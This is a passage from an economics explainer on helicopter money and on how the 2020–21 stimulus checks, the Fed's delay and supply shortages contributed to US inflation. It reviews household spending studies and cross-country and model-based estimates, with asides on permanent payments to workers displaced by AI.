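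They argue that if the government hands out more cash than people want to hold, people deposit the excess and their banks end up with extra reserves. Banks as a group cannot get rid of reserves, because a bank that lends them out only passes them to another bank. If reserves earn no interest, every bank tries to lend its surplus overnight, and the overnight interest rate drops to zero.

A central bank that wants higher interest rates can pay interest on the reserves, but the reserves then work like government debt, as Cecchetti and Schoenholtz also argue. Or it can make banks hold the reserves without interest, which is a tax that banks will share with their customers. So helicopter money is, in Borio and Disyatat's words, "just fiscal policy dressed up", unless interest rates stay at zero forever and the central bank gives up control of inflation.

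The table applies this to Ana's $1,400 when the central bank targets a 5% interest rate, assuming short-term government debt also pays 5%.

| What happens to the $1,400 | Yearly cost | Who bears it | Can the central bank hold its rate at 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treasury borrows it from the public | $70 | taxpayers | yes |
| Reserves that pay interest | $70 | taxpayers, through lower central-bank profits | yes |
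| Compulsory reserves that pay nothing | $70 | banks and their customers | yes |
| Surplus reserves that pay nothing | $0 | nobody | no, the rate falls to zero |
| Extra currency that people choose to hold | $70 | holders, in exchange for convenience | yes |

The government gets a lasting saving without a forced tax only in the last row, and the public chooses how much currency to hold. Most of the cost of a drop therefore depends on the rate paid on reserves. In a footnote, Buiter allows for money that pays interest, and the yearly saving becomes the gap between the rate on bonds and the rate on money. That gap is zero for reserves that pay the market rate.

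### Turner's reply

Adair Turner, a former head of Britain's financial regulator, favors money-financed deficits and accepts that somebody eventually pays. In *Who will willingly hold non-interest-bearing money?*, he proposes a way to finance deficits with money without losing control of interest rates. The central bank would pay no interest on a fixed compulsory amount of reserves and its policy rate on the rest. Banks would still compare other rates with what they earn on an extra dollar of reserves, so the policy rate would still govern market interest rates.

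Suppose these unpaid reserves make up 5% of banks' assets and loans make up the rest. The policy rate rises from zero to 2%, and competition forces banks to pay depositors 2 percentage points more. Because banks earn nothing on the compulsory reserves, they charge borrowers 2.1 points more instead of the usual 2. If the central bank thinks that is too tight, it can raise its rate to 1.9% instead.

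Central banks have used a similar device for the opposite purpose, to protect bank profits. When the Swiss and Danish central banks set negative interest rates, they charged banks for holding reserves but exempted some of those reserves, as Borio and Zabai (2016) explain in *Unconventional monetary policies*. The charge on the last unit of reserves still steered market rates, while banks paid less on average. This supports Turner's view that compulsory reserves would work in practice, but Borio and Disyatat do not deny that. They object that a tax the size of the interest bill cancels the stimulus.

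Turner's answer to that objection depends on timing. In a World Economic Forum (2016) article, he considers an economy at full employment, where a money-financed stimulus could only raise prices and inflation would eventually wipe out the gain in people's wealth. He replies that this "inflation tax" can't arise unless inflation rises. The same reasoning applies to the tax on banks. If interest rates start at zero and everybody saves the transfer, spending and prices don't rise, so the central bank has no reason to raise rates and nobody pays the tax. It makes little sense to save for a tax that comes only after people have spent, so at least some of them will spend.

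This is a good answer for an economy at zero interest rates with inflation below target, which is the case Turner had in mind. It shows that demand will rise, but not by how much. The answer also requires the public to trust that the government won't withdraw the money first. Borio and Disyatat expect people to suspect that it will, which would weaken the effect.

The case for financing transfers with new money instead of debt is much weaker when interest rates are already above zero, as they are in the United States in 2026. The Fed would immediately have to pay interest on the new reserves or, by not paying it, effectively tax the banks that hold them. Borio and Disyatat are right that financing transfers with interest-bearing reserves costs the government about as much as short-term borrowing.

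The drop could still raise prices, because government borrowing can also raise spending if the money goes to people who will spend it. In Mainly Macro's *Money and Debt* (2016), the economist Simon Wren-Lewis says his case for helicopter money never depended on its being stronger than ordinary fiscal policy. He values it because it may be quicker, avoids fights over government debt and leaves no chance of monetary offset, in which the central bank raises interest rates to cancel the effect of a deficit. That last advantage assumes the central bank wants the extra spending. If Congress set the payments and the Fed thought them inflationary, the Fed could still raise the rate it pays on reserves.

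Permanent payments would also make Turner's interest-free reserves far more burdensome. His 5% comes from a British example in which the Bank of England finances a deficit of 2% of GDP for three years, creating about £100 billion of reserves against £1.9 trillion of bank loans. After a single episode, the burden shrinks as lending grows. If lending grows by 66% over ten years, these reserves fall from 5% to 3% of loans, and at a policy rate of 5% banks need to charge borrowers about 0.15 percentage points extra.

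If the government instead paid out 2% of GDP every year forever, and GDP and lending both grew by 5% a year in nominal terms, the reserves that earn no interest would level off at about 42% of GDP, or 27% of banks' loans and reserves. At the same policy rate, banks would have to charge about 1.8 percentage points extra on loans. Borrowers would have good reason to go to lenders that hold no reserves, so the tax would fall on fewer bank loans. To stop this, the central bank could start paying interest on the reserves or hold its policy rate down, which is the choice Borio and Disyatat describe.

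## How the checks became higher prices

The pandemic checks could raise prices only if people spent them and businesses could not supply everything that buyers wanted at the old prices. The Fed could also have stopped the price increases by raising interest rates. Researchers know most about the spending because they could follow individual households' purchases before and after the money arrived.

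### What households did with the money

A household's marginal propensity to consume is the share of extra income that it spends within a given period. If Ana spends $350 of her $1,400 within three months, her marginal propensity to consume is 25%.

*Income, Liquidity, and the Consumption Response to the 2020 Economic Stimulus Payments* (Baker, Farrokhnia and colleagues, 2021) used anonymous bank transactions to measure how 38,379 users of SaverLife, a nonprofit app that helps people save, responded to the first checks. These users received about $36,000 a year on average, and the median user had $98 in linked accounts just before most checks arrived. The researchers compared each user's spending before and after the deposit, and compared recipients with users who got nothing that day. After reweighting the sample to resemble the US population, they found that recipients spent 14 cents of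 each dollar in the first week, 22 cents in the first month and just over 25 cents in three months. Without the reweighting, the three-month figure was about 37 cents.

Users with less than $100 in the bank spent over half of the check within three months, while users with more than $1,000 spent about 15%. Recipients also paid more toward their credit cards, rent and mortgages, although many lenders were letting borrowers postpone payments.

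Baker and colleagues also surveyed about a thousand SaverLife users, which let them test Ricardian equivalence directly. They found no sign that users who expected higher taxes spent less of their checks. Users who expected to lose their jobs or benefits saved considerably more. The sample is small, but the results suggest that people saved because they feared for their own incomes rather than because of government debt.

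Parker, Schild and colleagues (2022), in *Economic Impact Payments and Household Spending during the Pandemic*, studied all three rounds of payments with the Consumer Expenditure Survey, in which the Bureau of Labor Statistics interviews a national sample of households every three months. Almost everyone got the money within a few weeks, so the researchers could learn little by comparing early recipients with late ones. They mainly compared similar households that received different amounts or nothing.

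In the three months when the first check arrived, households spent between 4.6% and 15.8% of it on nondurable goods and services, which make up roughly 44% of the spending in the survey. They spent a similar share of the second check on these, and close to none of the third. Counting all spending, including durable goods such as cars and furniture, households spent about 24% of their payments in the three months of arrival.

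Other researchers using bank and card records found that people spent as much as 46% or 66% of the first check within weeks, depending on the study. Parker and colleagues think these figures are so high probably because the samples contain many poorer households. Average income in the 46% study was about $21,000. Researchers using bank records can also overstate spending by mistaking a payment on an old debt for a new purchase. The Consumer Expenditure Survey can understate spending because people forget some of what they bought.

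In *How Did U.S. Consumers Use Their Stimulus Payments?*, Coibion, Gorodnichenko and Weber (2020) surveyed members of the Nielsen Homescan panel, who record their shopping for market research. On average, respondents said they had spent 42% of the first check, saved 27% and used 31% to repay debt. But only 15% of respondents said they had used it mostly to increase their spending. Some of the 42% probably went to groceries and bills that people would have paid for anyway.

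The New York Fed (2021) asked roughly 1,300 households the same kind of question about each round of checks. The table gives the average share of the check that went to each use. ABC News (2021) reported the third-round figures from the same survey.

| Round | Spent or donated | Saved or invested | Used to repay debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| First ($1,200 per adult) | 29% | 36% | 35% |
| Second ($600) | 26% | 37% | 37% |
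| Third ($1,400) | 25% | 42% | 34% |

Only about a third of the households had received the third check when they answered, so that row mostly describes plans. What people say about their checks is loosely related to what they buy. Parker and his coauthors found in an earlier paper, *Household Spending Responses to the Economic Impact Payments of 2020*, that households who said they mostly spent the first check had spent 14.3% of it on nondurable goods and services. Those who said they mostly paid off debt had spent 5.9%, and those who said they mostly saved had spent nothing extra.

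Most of these studies find that households spent less than half of the money in the first few months. Parker and colleagues' estimates imply much the same over a longer period. They estimate that in the three-month period when a check arrived and the three months after it, households spent roughly 45% of the first check, 60% of the second and essentially none of the third. The government sent $271 billion, $141 billion and $402 billion in the three rounds, so households spent about $207 billion of the $814 billion total, or a quarter. The six-month estimates are statistically uncertain, and the figure for the third round is probably too low because households seem to have under-reported that check.

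### Why people spent less of the later checks

The first checks reached many people who did not urgently need them. By mid-2020 the government had sent about 145 million payments, while employment had fallen by 22 million. Shops and restaurants were closed or felt unsafe. Still, some households needed the money at once. Parker and colleagues found that those with less than $2,000 in cash and similar savings spent the first check at about two and a half times the rate of the middle third of households. Households with more than $12,500 spent almost none of it. People who could not do their jobs from home also spent more.

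These differences mostly faded in the later rounds. By 2021 many poorer households had received unemployment benefits and an earlier check or two, and had spent less than usual for months. The third check was also the largest, and in theory people spend a smaller share of a large windfall than of a small one. A family that gets $300 may spend it all on a repair it had put off, but a family that gets $5,600 will have money left after its postponed repairs.

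The payments grew larger as the need for them became less urgent. In the first quarter of 2021 the government sent $473 billion in checks, equal to 8.7% of that quarter's GDP. The New York Fed reports that in January 2021, when the second checks arrived, real personal income rose 9.7% and real consumer spending rose 3.0%. Households saved 19.8% of their after-tax income that month.

These results are a poor guide to how people would spend a permanent income. The checks were one-time payments, and people usually save much of a windfall and spend most of a regular income. Someone who has lost a job to AI and gets a payment every month would spend more like the SaverLife users with under $100 in the bank, and would have even less reason to save for the next month.

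### Savings left over in 2021

Money that people saved or used to pay down debt in 2021 could still raise prices in 2022. Someone who pays $500 off a credit card, for example, can borrow it again later.

According to the San Francisco Fed's *Pandemic Savings Are Gone* (2024), Americans had built up $2.1 trillion in excess savings by August 2021. This is how much more they had saved since March 2020 than the earlier trend implied, counting debt repayment as saving. The roughly $600 billion of check money that households had not spent within six months would account for a little under 30% of the total. The rest came from other federal support and from people spending less on travel, restaurants and other services.

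After August 2021, households drew down these savings by about $70 billion a month, or around 5% of consumer spending, until none were left in March 2024. The drawdown began as inflation was climbing toward its peak. Each dollar could also support more than a dollar of spending, since one person's spending is another's income.

The household studies cannot confirm this part of the story. Parker and colleagues had too little data to measure spending more than about six months after a check, and they say only that the savings contributed to strong household finances as the pandemic faded. A Brookings summary of their work suggests that the savings may also have contributed to demand and price increases. The San Francisco Fed's total depends heavily on the assumed trend, and its economists note that a strong job market and rising share and house prices also supported spending. Still, the timing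 fits, and it would be odd if households had saved $2.1 trillion, used it all within three years and spent no more than they otherwise would have.

### The 2008 rebates and the price of cars

Orchard, Ramey and Wieland (2025), in *Micro MPCs and Macro Counterfactuals*, doubt that rebates raise total spending by much. They studied the $100 billion in tax rebates that the government sent in 2008. An influential earlier study by Parker and others had found that households spent 50–90% of that money within three months.

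Orchard and colleagues calculated what spending would have been without the rebates if that estimate were right. Spending on new motor vehicles would have fallen from $17 billion in March 2008 to under $3 billion in June, then recovered to about $14 billion a month in August and September. Actual spending was $12 billion even in April 2009, the worst month of the recession. Forecasters at the time expected nothing like that collapse and recovery, which suggests the estimate was too high.

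They found that the earlier researchers had left out relevant variables, compared new recipients with households whose spending was still responding to an earlier rebate, and not allowed for errors in how households reported their rebates. Correcting these errors lowered the estimated share that households spent to 30%, all of it on vehicles.

The total effect was smaller still because carmakers and dealers could not quickly supply more vehicles, so rebate recipients drove up the price and other people put off buying. In the paper's preferred calculation, total consumer spending rose by only 6 cents for each dollar of rebates.

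For the pandemic checks, the 30% figure is not far from the 24% that Parker and colleagues found with newer methods, so the studies roughly agree about what recipients did. How much recipients displaced other buyers remains uncertain. In Orchard and colleagues' model, if recipients spend 30 cents of each dollar on durable goods, total spending rises by less than 10 cents. If they spend it on nondurable goods, total spending rises by 40 cents, because producers can make more of them without raising prices much. Baker and colleagues found that the first checks went mainly to food and other nondurables. Parker and colleagues found a mix closer to 2008, with some extra spending on durables in the first two rounds. The evidence is therefore consistent with a wide range of effects on total spending.

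Prices can also rise when checks have only a small effect on how much people buy. In the 2008 case, higher car prices held down total purchases.

### Demand that producers could not meet

In the small economy that makes 100 baskets of goods a year, the extra $500 raised the price of a basket from $100 to $105 because output stayed the same. If idle workers can make five more baskets, the price stays at $100. If they can make only two more, it rises to about $103. Economists call supply inelastic when output rises little even though buyers will pay more.

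*Fiscal policy and the pandemic-era surge in US inflation* (Dynan and Elmendorf, 2024) documents that many policymakers and analysts thought output would rise to meet the demand from the pandemic programs and that inflation would change little. This was a reasonable guess given the previous decade. Unemployment had fallen to 3.7% by July 2019 while inflation stayed below the Fed's 2% target, and many economists had concluded that governments did too little after the 2008 crisis.

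The programs sped up the recovery. By the end of 2021, output and unemployment were almost back to the levels forecast before the pandemic. But by then demand exceeded what the economy could produce. Dynan and Elmendorf conclude that inflation rose mainly because supply was fairly inelastic at that level of demand, and that new supply problems after the initial impact of COVID-19 played a smaller part.

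A shift in spending from services to goods made the shortage worse. With many services closed or risky, households bought furniture, electronics, cars and exercise equipment, which depend on factories and ports that cannot expand in a few months. Prices of services such as haircuts and flights did not fall enough to offset the higher prices of goods, because firms seldom cut prices and wages. Such a shift can therefore raise the overall price level even when total spending is unchanged, and the checks increased total spending while the shift was happening.

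After factories and shipping recovered, inflation moved to services. In early 2023, services inflation was still high, though goods inflation had almost disappeared. One explanation is that workers whose pay had fallen behind prices in 2021 and 2022 sought raises, and services depend heavily on labor. Alves and Violante (2026), in *Inflation vs Inclusion*, cite work by Lorenzoni and Werning on how this kind of wage catch-up can keep prices and wages rising after the original shortages end.

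Other economists attribute more of the inflation to supply. *Are Fiscal Transfers Inflationary?* (2026), a Philadelphia Fed working paper, finds that transfers explain a sizable share of the rise in prices up to the middle of 2021, after which supply-chain disruptions and other supply shocks dominate. It also finds that the transfers prevented a fall in output per person like that of the Great Depression. *Does Unconventional Monetary and Fiscal Policy Contribute to the COVID Inflation Surge* (2024), a Bank of Canada paper, finds that the policies had no effect on inflation because the stimulus also helped supply, which held prices down.

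Part of the disagreement arises because a shortage can come from either supply or demand. Suppose a port can unload 100 ships a week, and illness cuts this to 90. If shoppers want 85 shiploads, the port can still unload them all. If the checks lead shoppers to want 95, freight prices jump, and a researcher looking at shipping data sees a supply disruption. Alves and Violante reproduce this in a model of the US economy by cutting firms' maximum capacity in the middle of a recession. If the central bank follows its usual rule for setting interest rates, demand stays below the lower limit and the cut does no harm. If it holds its rate near zero for longer, demand hits the limit for three quarters, and inflation jumps.

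On this reasoning, the checks may have helped cause the later inflation even if it is described as a supply problem. But some shortages, such as the energy shortage after Russia invaded Ukraine, would have raised prices without any checks.

Transfers can also reduce supply directly, because people with more savings can afford to work less. In Alves and Violante's model, the transfers lowered the number of people working or looking for work in 2022. The effect was limited for one-time payments. A permanent income well above subsistence would give people a much stronger reason to leave work, though this would matter less if AI were doing the work.

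### Whether the Phillips curve steepened

The Phillips curve relates how hard an economy is running to how fast its prices rise. Before the pandemic it looked almost flat in the United States, since unemployment fell from 10% in 2009 to 3.5% in 2019 while inflation hardly moved. If it was still flat in 2021, the demand from the checks should have raised inflation only slightly.

Pierpaolo Benigno and Gauti Eggertsson (2023), in *It's Baaack*, argue that the Phillips curve is flat only while workers are available, which they measure by the number of job vacancies per unemployed person. When this ratio is below one, employers can hire without raising wages much. When it is above one, employers compete for too few workers, and wages and prices rise quickly. In the United States, the ratio has exceeded one only a few times in the past century, mostly in wartime. It did so again in 2021, and by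 spring 2022 it was about two.

Paul Beaudry, Chenyu Hou and Franck Portier (2024) find in *The Dominant Role of Expectations and Broad-Based Supply Shocks in Driving Inflation* that a nearly flat curve still fits the data after 2020. Once their estimates include supply shocks and survey measures of the inflation people expect in the near future, the tight job market explains little more of the rise in prices. In their account, people saw prices rising throughout the economy, expected further increases, and set their own prices and wages accordingly.

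The two sides differ mainly over how to treat expectations. If people expected inflation because of supply shocks, Beaudry and colleagues are right to treat expectations as a separate cause. But if people expected it partly because demand was already pushing up prices, including expectations in the equation understates the effect of demand. Nobody can fully separate the two explanations, because the checks, the shortages and the rise in expectations all came within about a year.

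The fall in inflation does not show whether the Phillips curve is steep or flat. Unemployment was 3.6% in June 2022, when inflation peaked, and still 3.6% a year later, when inflation had fallen by two thirds. On a steep curve, a modest fall in demand can lower inflation a lot, and employers can cancel vacancies without firing anyone. The same figures also fit a flat curve with supply shocks that faded.

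Alves and Violante take a middle position. Their Phillips curve is a straight line with a gentle slope, but the whole line shifts upward when firms reach maximum capacity, so demand can then cause a burst of inflation.

If Benigno and Eggertsson are right, transfers are fairly safe while many people are out of work but become inflationary quite suddenly when workers run short. In an economy where AI has displaced many workers, labor shortages would then be unlikely to cause inflation, but shortages of something else, such as electricity or housing, still could. If Beaudry and colleagues are right, the risk of inflation depends less on the job market and more on what people expect. In that case a large one-time payment could do little harm, while a promise of permanent payments might raise expected inflation even with high unemployment.

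### The Fed's delay

The Fed cut its interest rate almost to zero in March 2020 and kept it there until March 2022, when prices were already nearly 8% higher than a year earlier. It also kept adding to its bond holdings until then.

The Fed delayed raising rates because it had promised to wait. In August 2020 it announced that it would aim for inflation moderately above 2% for some time after periods below 2%. It also said it would respond when employment was too low, but no longer when it was merely high. In September its policy committee said it would hold the rate near zero until the labor market had reached maximum employment and inflation had reached 2% and was on course to exceed it for a while. Previously the Fed had often raised rates early to head off expected inflation, as it did in 2015, when unemployment was 5% and inflation was still below 2%. Many economists came to see that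 increase as a mistake that had hurt low-paid workers.

By the spring of 2021, inflation had met the Fed's condition for raising rates, but employment had not, and most Fed officials expected inflation to fade on its own. So the Fed kept its rate near zero while prices rose faster, which made borrowing steadily cheaper in real terms. Someone who borrowed $10,000 for a year at 3% while prices rose 7% paid back $10,300, which bought about 4% less than the original loan. Keeping the rate near zero therefore added to demand as inflation rose.

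Alves and Violante used a model to estimate what would have happened under other policies. The model has households with different skills, savings and job prospects, includes the checks and the extra unemployment benefits, and matches the actual path of inflation and unemployment. They reran the recovery with a stricter Fed, with no fiscal support after the CARES Act, and with both changes. In the model, inflation was much milder if either policy was tighter, so the actual surge required both the later rounds of payments and the Fed's promise.

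They also found that most households would have been modestly better off if the government had made the same payments and the Fed had focused on inflation. If the Fed had been just as lenient but the government had cut the payments, households at every skill level would have been much worse off. However, much of the benefit of the payments came from giving cash to people with few savings, which would help them in ordinary times too.

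These results depend on the model's assumptions. Alves and Violante attribute 75% of the unexplained price pressure of 2020–22 to capacity limits, which bind only when demand is high enough. If more of the pressure came from shocks that would have happened whatever the level of demand, tighter policy would have achieved less. In their model, the government raises taxes from 2030 to cover the payments, so the transfer is not money-financed. Kaplan and Miyahara (2025) assume that no future tax covers the payments, but reach broadly similar conclusions about the trade-off between inflation and jobs.

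### Monetary offset

Scott Sumner (2026), in *Fiscal shocks, inflation and the Lucas Critique*, puts the responsibility more squarely on the central bank. He argues that deficits raise inflation only when monetary offset fails, because a Fed doing its job would cancel the extra demand with higher interest rates.

Sumner's main example is Ronald Reagan's presidency. Gabriel Fritsch and Zachary Mazlish measured how news changes the outlook for deficits, and Reagan's election in 1980 was by far the largest expansionary fiscal shock they found since the Second World War. Deficits did grow as Congress cut taxes and raised military spending, but inflation fell from double digits in 1979–81 to about 4% in 1982–89 because the Fed had made money very tight. Sumner uses their estimates to calculate that Reagan's election should have raised expected inflation by about 0.2 percentage points, but actual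 inflation fell by about 8 points.

In the 1970s, the two largest fiscal shocks were budgets under Nixon and Ford that reduced deficits, but inflation was high and rising because the Fed kept monetary policy loose. In 2013 the government cut spending and raised taxes, and the Fed eased policy to compensate. The slowdown that many economists had predicted did not come.

Sumner argues that in 2021 the Fed wanted spending to grow faster, so it had no wish to offset the checks. He compares the question of blame to a bus that runs off a mountain road with no guardrail. Either a careful driver or a guardrail would have prevented the crash, so the careless driving and the missing guardrail both caused it. We therefore cannot infer from 2021 what the same checks would do under a Fed that has learned from that year. This is an example of the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 warning that a statistical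 relation observed under one policy can break down when the policy changes.

Sumner's argument has two weaknesses. He treats any inflation that follows a deficit as a failure of the Fed, so almost no evidence could show that the deficit was to blame. Monetary offset can also bring high unemployment, as in the early 1980s, when the rate reached nearly 11% before inflation came down.

The years after 2022 are a partial test of how deficits affect inflation. From March 2022 to July 2023, the Fed raised its policy rate from near zero to above 5%. Inflation fell sharply after June 2022, even though the federal deficit grew from a little over 5% of GDP in fiscal year 2022 to more than 6% in each of the next two years. Deficits alone did not determine inflation, much as in the Reagan years.

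It is harder to say how much of the fall the Fed caused. Inflation peaked only three months after the Fed's first rate increase, and economists usually expect higher rates to take a year or more to have their full effect. Supply chains were also recovering, and the government was sending no new checks. Inflation from one-time payments would have ended even if the Fed had done nothing. Unemployment also barely rose, unlike in the 1980s.

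Total dollar spending is a better guide to demand, since a recovery in supply lets people buy more with the same dollars but gives them no reason to spend fewer. Growth in dollar spending slowed from around 10% a year in 2021 and 2022 to under 7% in 2023. So demand growth did slow, whether because of higher interest rates or because households were running out of pandemic money.

The price level also supports Sumner's view that total spending was excessive. Alves and Violante estimate that prices were about 10% above their earlier trend at the end of 2024, when output was back near its own trend. Spending in dollars equals prices times output, so it must also have been about 10% above trend. Temporary shortages cannot explain that by themselves. The Fed could have prevented the excess spending by raising rates in 2021, though jobs might have recovered more slowly.

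### A central bank that has promised to accommodate the payments

The Reagan example would apply if the Fed were free to offset the demand created by a permanent income. Recipients would still get their money and spend it, but higher interest rates would make other people and firms spend less on houses, cars and equipment. Inflation could stay near 2%. The payments would then transfer purchasing power without adding to it, and would produce little of the extra demand that supporters of helicopter money want.

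Even if the Fed promised never to withdraw the new money, it could still raise the rate it pays on reserves. It would lose control only if it also promised to hold rates down, or if the growing interest bill led the government to press it to do so, a danger known as fiscal dominance.

If the Fed did promise to hold rates down, 2021 would be the closer precedent, but several conditions would make inflation worse than it was then. Americans saved most of the pandemic checks for months, partly because they were one-time payments and there was little to spend them on. People living on a monthly payment would spend it as it came. As inflation rose, a fixed interest rate would again make borrowing cheaper in real terms and add to demand. Firms that knew more payments were coming would raise prices sooner, as Galí warned.

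The Fed's September 2020 promise to keep interest rates near zero also had conditions for ending it, and the Fed raised rates 18 months later. A permanent commitment to accommodate the payments would have no such conditions. Sumner expects a repeat of the pandemic stimulus to cause less inflation, because today's Fed would respond sooner. That applies only if the law creating the payments leaves the Fed free to do so.

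## Estimates from economic models and from comparing countries

Economists can't observe 2021 without the checks, so they compare actual inflation with a counterfactual, an estimate of what inflation would have been with less federal support. Their results vary widely. Within six months of each other, two groups of economists at the San Francisco Fed put the effect at about 0.3 and about 3 percentage points a year.

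### Two estimates from one bank

In the San Francisco Fed's *Is the American Rescue Plan Taking Us Back to the ’60s?* (2021), Regis Barnichon, Luiz Oliveira and Adam Shapiro forecast how much the American Rescue Plan would add to inflation. They first estimated how federal spending affects the number of vacancies per unemployed person, their measure of the job market, using more than a century of American data on spending increases caused by wars and geopolitical crises. Because governments don't start wars to end recessions, what happens to the economy afterward is good evidence of the spending's effects. They estimated that spending $1.9 trillion over 2021 would leave the ratio about 0.6 higher at the end of that year and a little under 0.5 higher at the end of 2022.

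They then used a Phillips curve, estimated on data from 1960 to 2021, to calculate how much the tighter job market would raise inflation. They estimated that it would add about 0.3 percentage points to core inflation (which excludes food and energy) in 2021, a bit more than 0.2 points in 2022 and almost nothing in 2023. They assumed that people's long-run inflation expectations would stay as stable as they had been for twenty years.

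*Why Is U.S. Inflation Higher than in Other Countries?* (Jordà, Liu, Nechio and Rivera-Reyes, March 2022) compares the United States with Canada, the United Kingdom and seven countries in continental Europe to study the effects of pandemic support. Its measure of demand is real disposable income per person, which is income after taxes and transfers, adjusted for inflation. This income jumped in the United States after the CARES Act and again after the American Rescue Plan, but rose only moderately in the other countries.

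They divided the countries into an "active" group with generous support and a "passive" group with less, and estimated how inflation in the two groups diverged as their incomes diverged. They calculated that if US support had been as moderate as the passive group's, US core inflation in the fourth quarter of 2021 would have been about 3 percentage points lower.

This estimate is larger than the one from the raw comparison. Before the pandemic, American core inflation had run about 1 point above the other countries' average. In December 2021 it was 5.5%, against about 2.5% for the others, so the gap had widened by roughly 2 points. The estimate is probably larger because it compares the United States only with the less generous countries.

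The two San Francisco estimates differ tenfold partly because the first covers only the American Rescue Plan, which accounted for $1.9 trillion of the roughly $5 trillion in federal support. Scaling up the first estimate in proportion gives about 0.8 points a year for the whole response, which is still only about a quarter of the second estimate.

Most of the remaining difference comes from the Phillips curve. Barnichon and his coauthors used one that mostly reflects decades in which inflation responded little to the job market, and they held long-run expectations fixed. The 2022 group let the relationship change during the pandemic. Vacancies per unemployed person climbed to record levels, as Barnichon's group had expected, but inflation rose many times more than their curve implied. Their use of wartime data does not explain the shortfall. It should have made their estimate too high, because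 the government spends every dollar of a military purchase, while households saved most of their checks at first.

The larger estimate has its own weakness, since it rests on ten countries and two unusual years. Anything else that set the United States apart in 2021, such as a faster reopening, could be mistaken for an effect of the transfers. Liu, Rivera-Reyes and their coauthors report considerable uncertainty and note that the much smaller figure from 2021 falls within their confidence range, so the two estimates do not statistically contradict each other.

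### Comparing stimulus with inflation across countries

De Soyres, Santacreu and Young (2022), economists at the Federal Reserve Board and the St. Louis Fed, used a larger set of countries in *Fiscal policy and excess inflation during Covid-19*. They first examined whether stimulus changed consumption and industrial production, using smartphone location data to track lockdowns and reopenings. When people stayed at home, spending on goods fell less in countries with large stimulus, and when people went out again, it rose more. They found no significant effect on spending on services, and industrial production followed much the same path whether the stimulus was large or small.

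They then calculated each country's excess inflation (its 12-month rate at the end of 2021 minus its 2015–19 average) and related it to stimulus in that country and in its trading partners. Domestic stimulus was associated with 2.5 percentage points of excess inflation in the United States and 1.8 points in the euro area. American stimulus was also associated with about 0.5 points in the United Kingdom, because Americans bought more imports, which raised prices abroad.

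The St. Louis Fed's version of the study gives an American figure of 2.6 points, according to Reason's *COVID Stimulus Spending Played 'Sizable Role' in Inflation*. US inflation was 7.9% in February 2022, so the stimulus would explain about a third of it. The researchers studied inflation in excess of the 2015–19 average, and the stimulus would explain closer to half of that excess.

De Soyres and colleagues call these calculations illustrative and say they may be at the higher end of the possible effect. Countries that suffered most from the pandemic may have spent more and also had a stronger rebound. The estimated effect of the stimulus would then include inflation that the rebound would have caused anyway. But the comparison stops before inflation peaked, and households were still spending their savings in 2022 and 2023, so it may also miss some of the effect.

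Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, estimated that fiscal stimulus added 1 to 4 percentage points to inflation. His range includes both cross-country estimates for the United States but not the first San Francisco forecast.

### Energy, food and shortages

In *What Caused the U.S. Pandemic-Era Inflation?* (2023), Ben Bernanke, a former Fed chair, and Olivier Blanchard, a former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), divided inflation among the pressures that pushed up prices and wages, rather than estimating the effect of federal support. Blanchard had warned in early 2021 that the American Rescue Plan might overheat the job market.

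Their model has four equations. Prices depend on wages, on energy and food prices, and on shortages. Wages depend on vacancies per unemployed person and on the inflation people expect over the next year. Short-run expectations depend on recent inflation and on long-run expectations, which respond slowly to inflation. They measured shortages by how often Americans searched Google for "shortage", a measure that explained prices much better than standard indexes of shipping and supplier delays. The searches peaked in May 2021.

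Bernanke and Blanchard estimated most of the model on data from 1990 to 2019. For their counterfactual, they kept shortages and the job market as they were at the end of 2019 and let food and energy prices rise only as fast as wages. Inflation would then have stayed at about 2% or slightly more. They attributed the difference between this path and actual inflation as follows:

- In the second quarter of 2021, shortages were the largest source of inflation.
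- From late 2021 to mid-2022, energy prices accounted for much of the rise, and they accounted for much of the fall in the second half of 2022.
- The job market held inflation down in 2020 and early 2021. Its contribution then grew steadily, but it was still not the main source in early 2023.

The inflation Blanchard had feared came, but mostly not through the job market. Bernanke and Blanchard (2025) reached the same conclusion in *What Caused the US Pandemic-Era Inflation?*, the journal version of the study. They also worked with ten central banks on *An Analysis of Pandemic-Era Inflation in 11 Economies*, and found that supply disruptions and jumps in food and energy prices were the main cause worldwide as well.

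The model also gives different results for one-time and continuing pressures. After a single jump in energy prices, most of the extra inflation disappears within a quarter. If the job market becomes permanently tighter, with 0.59 more vacancies per unemployed person, inflation is 0.7 percentage points higher after six quarters and 1 point higher after twelve, and it keeps rising by about 0.15 points a year. Permanent payments that kept employers short of workers would resemble the second case.

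These results don't rule out a substantial role for federal support, because Bernanke and Blanchard attribute part of the rise in energy and food prices to demand. They found that a common trend explained 66% of the variation in the prices of 19 commodities, from metals to farm products. Droughts and mine closures seldom happen together, so when all these prices rise at once, the cause is probably stronger global demand. They conclude that demand, including demand from American fiscal and monetary policy, was the main reason energy and food prices rose early in the pandemic. Russia's invasion of Ukraine then caused another jump.

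### The case that demand caused most of the inflation

*The drivers of post-pandemic inflation* (Giannone and Primiceri, 2024) attributes more than half of the rise and fall in American inflation to demand, and an even larger share in the euro area.

Their basic model uses only output and consumer prices. Unexpectedly strong demand raises both, while a supply problem raises prices and lowers output. They estimated the model on data from 1997 to 2019, forecast output and prices from the end of 2019, and used these patterns to divide the forecast errors into demand and supply effects.

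Suppose past supply problems cut output by 4% for each point they added to inflation. If inflation then rises by 5 points, supply alone can explain it only if output is 20% below the forecast. If output is close to the forecast, stronger demand must have been raising it at the same time. In Giannone and Primiceri's estimates, supply problems do reduce output a lot and raise inflation little, because before the pandemic the Fed and the European Central Bank (ECB) reliably raised interest rates to hold inflation near 2%.

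In this approach, "demand" includes much more than government payments. If a central bank doesn't raise interest rates after an energy shock, as it formerly would have, the model attributes the extra inflation to demand. When Giannone and Primiceri added interest rates to the model, they found that unusually loose monetary policy contributed about as much to inflation as all other demand factors combined, including government support and people's eagerness to spend after the lockdowns.

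Their results therefore imply a much smaller role for the checks than "more than half" suggests. If demand explains a little over half of the surge, and loose money about half of that, other sources of demand explain somewhat more than a quarter. Inflation peaked about 7 points above the Fed's target, so that share would be around 2 points, not far from de Soyres and colleagues' figure. This calculation is rough, and the checks were only one part of those 2 points.

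### Whether a shortage counts as supply or demand

The two decompositions differ mainly in how they treat energy prices and shortages. Bernanke and Blanchard take them as given and measure their effect on inflation. Giannone and Primiceri ask what caused them. In a version of their model with energy prices, strong demand caused most of the rise in energy prices in both the United States and Europe. Energy-supply problems added less, even at their peak in early 2022. Giannone and Primiceri do not think their results conflict with Bernanke and Blanchard's, because energy prices can account for much of inflation even if demand caused most of their rise.

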